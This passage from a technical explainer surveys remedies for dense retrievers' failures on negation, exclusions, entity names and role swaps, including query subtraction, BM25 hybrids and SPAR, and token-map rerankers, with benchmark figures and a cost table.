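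E-SENS also shows that a single query vector can exclude a concept in text search. Dot products are linear, so subtracting the trap's weighted score from the query's score gives the same ranking as searching once with $q - \beta q_{\text{trap}}$. The method first puts the two sets of scores on a common scale, which only changes the weight of each vector. The search could therefore run on an existing index without changing the stored documents.

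The right penalty differs between datasets. On 323 exclusion questions from *BoolQuestions*, a penalty of 0.3 left the unwanted passage in the top five for at least 95% of questions with all four embedding models. Raising the penalty to 0.8 reduced that to 50–57%, but it also reduced the share of questions with the right passage in the top five from about 97% to 88–90%. The test is also hard to pass because the collection has only 646 passages, with few others on each subject to displace the unwanted one from the top five.

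The penalty also lowers the scores of correct documents that mention the excluded subject only in passing, such as a film's page that lists the excluded actor. Kim and colleagues suggest checking individual passages or phrases to distinguish these documents from ones that are mainly about the excluded subject.

A retriever that assigns weights to individual words can also be trained to give excluded words negative weights. Like other remedies that involve training, this one has a trade-off. *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (2025) reports that models with negative weights did worse on simple queries than a model with only positive weights.

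Splitting the query works for exclusions because the unwanted subject usually has documents of its own. It helps little when two documents make opposite claims about the same subject. For "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys?", the penalized part would be something like "countries that replaced nickel", which matches both paragraphs in the NevIR pair well. The penalty therefore lowers both scores and leaves their order to chance.

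### Adding word matching for names

Word matching addresses a different failure, in which the retriever returns biographies of other people for a question about Arve Furset's birthplace. A hybrid system runs BM25 and a dense retriever separately and combines their scores, so a document containing the right name gets a higher score even if the name hardly affects its vector.

*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* presents a way to get this benefit from vectors alone. Its researchers, at Meta, took 37 million sentences from Wikipedia, ran each through BM25, and trained a second dense model to rank BM25's top ten passages above lower-ranked ones. The combined system, SPAR, joins this model's vectors to those of an ordinary dense retriever end to end, so that the scores add up:

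$$s_{\text{SPAR}}(q,p) = s_{\text{dense}}(q,p) + \mu\, s_{\text{word}}(q,p)$$

The weight $\mu$ multiplies only the query's half of the word-matching score, so changing it doesn't require a new index. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct passage in the top 20.

| Method | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPR (dense) | 56.6% | 79.5% |
| BM25 | 70.8% | 62.9% |
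| DPR and BM25 combined | 73.3% | 82.6% |
| SPAR | 73.6% | 83.0% |

Both combinations beat each of their parts on both datasets. Unlike most negation training, this remedy also improved ordinary search. The researchers didn't train SPAR on EntityQuestions, but they chose $\mu$ using a separate part of that dataset.

A search took about 10 milliseconds with DPR, 20 with SPAR and 58 with the hybrid. But SPAR needed a 52 GB index for MS MARCO, compared with 27 GB for the hybrid, and took three days to train on 64 GPUs.

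These results are from 2021, and DPR is weak by current standards, so a newer retriever would probably gain less. It may still benefit somewhat, since BM25 beat a small modern embedding model more often than it lost on the single-object queries in CapRetrieval.

Word matching can't help with role swaps, because it ignores word order. Shuffling the words of each question lowered DPR's accuracy from 77.4% to 69.4%, but the model trained to imitate BM25 only dropped from 60.9% to 60.8%. Word matching doesn't fix negation either. The hybrid that Bian and colleagues built scored well below chance on NevIR.

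### Checking a shortlist

The remaining remedies try to catch the retriever's mistakes rather than prevent them, usually by passing the results of a fast search to a reranker. On NevIR, the best reranker got about twice as many pairs right as the best dense retriever.

The first stage limits what the reranker can achieve. If the right document is among the top 20 for 57% of queries, as with DPR on EntityQuestions, even a perfect reranker of those 20 can't succeed on more than 57%. Adding word matching raises that limit to about 73%.

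This limit matters much less for negation. A retriever that is barely sensitive to negation gives a passage and its negated version almost the same score, so it tends to return both, as the hybrid of Bian and colleagues did, and the reranker can choose between them. A loosely worded confirmation that competes with many near-verbatim denials is harder to handle, because it may fall outside the shortlist.

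### Why best matches miss a role swap

Ralev and colleagues looked for a method that needs less computation than a cross-encoder. Their checkers use the token vectors that the encoder has already produced to calculate the cosine between every query token and every candidate token, which gives a grid called the token similarity map.

In a simplified map for "dog bit man" and the swapped "man bit dog", a word's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours, so identical words have a similarity of 1.

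| | man | bit | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **bit** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **man** | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

MaxSim, the late-interaction score, takes the highest number in each row and averages them. Every row contains a 1, so the score is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1}{3} = 1$$

This is the same score that "dog bit man" gets against itself. There the three 1s run from top left to bottom right, and here from top right to bottom left, but MaxSim takes the highest number in each row, wherever it is. Averaging the whole grid doesn't help either, since both grids contain the same nine numbers.

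In a real encoder, attention gives "dog" a slightly different vector when it is the biter than when it is the bitten. If that lowered the two matches to 0.95 each, MaxSim would be 0.97, probably still above the score of a paraphrase with different words. A replaced entity is easier to catch. If "cat" replaced "dog" and their similarity was 0.7, the score would fall to 0.90.

Ralev and colleagues compared MaxSim with small networks that take the entire map as input and can learn from the positions of the matches. They first used each method to rerank the top 100 results on NanoBEIR, then applied it to 5,964 sentence pairs that differed in negation, in roles or modifiers, or in a spatial relation.

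With the encoder left unchanged, MaxSim was the best and most consistent reranker for ordinary search, but it scored the altered sentences nearly as high as an identical text. Good ordinary ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reject a changed claim. A small Transformer over the map scored the altered sentences much lower. When the researchers trained it together with the encoder, it also brought the largest and most reliable gains in ordinary search.

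The test doesn't show that the Transformer recognises meaning, because the reported scores cover only altered sentences, not paraphrases. The test pairs also come from the same generator as the training pairs, in which each sentence was its own positive example. A checker trained this way could do well by looking for an unbroken diagonal of 1s, which amounts to testing whether two texts are identical.

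Passive sentences would be a good test of this. "The man was bitten by the dog" means the same as "the dog bit the man" but reverses the order of the two nouns, so its matches cross over much as they do in the role swap. A checker that relied on position alone would reject both. To accept the passive and reject the role swap, it would have to use the information in the vectors for "was bitten by".

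### Cost, coverage and evidence

| Remedy | Extra work per query | Errors it addresses | Evidence beyond the data used to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted dimensions (Cao) | almost none | negation | small gain on a second test, larger after refitting |
| Penalty for unwanted objects (*Know-Thy-Not*) | parsing the query, extra similarities | exclusions | same settings on nine models, but only images and video |
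| Splitting and deleting (*BoolQuestions*) | a language-model call and more searches | exclusions | no fitting needed, but fewer right answers |
| Splitting and subtracting (E-SENS) | a language-model call and one more embedding | exclusions | works on two datasets, with different penalties |
| BM25 hybrid or SPAR | a second search or longer vectors | missed names | good, after choosing one weight |
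| Cross-encoder or language-model reranker | one pass per candidate, or one long prompt | negation, some exclusions | good on NevIR without training on it |
| Transformer over the token map (Ralev and colleagues) | a small network per candidate | negation, role swaps, spatial relations | ordinary search only; altered sentences came from the training generator |

No remedy covers every row, but some work well together. A hybrid first stage retrieves more passages with the right names, and a reranker can then separate the denials from the other results. Query splitting needs to run only when a query contains an exclusion.

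The evidence that these remedies work is weakest for role swaps. Only the Transformer over the token map has been tested directly on them, and that test had no paraphrases. Cross-encoders read both texts in full, so they have the information needed to detect a role swap, but NevIR doesn't measure whether they use it.

Rerankers that read both texts together don't always succeed, even at detecting disagreement. Qwen3's cross-encoder barely reduced the share of arguments for the wrong side, and the inference cross-encoder that Frias tried as a repair did well on one set of edits but scored close to chance on the next. Anyone choosing a reranker should test it on edits of their own documents, including paraphrases, and then on a second set that they didn't use to choose it.
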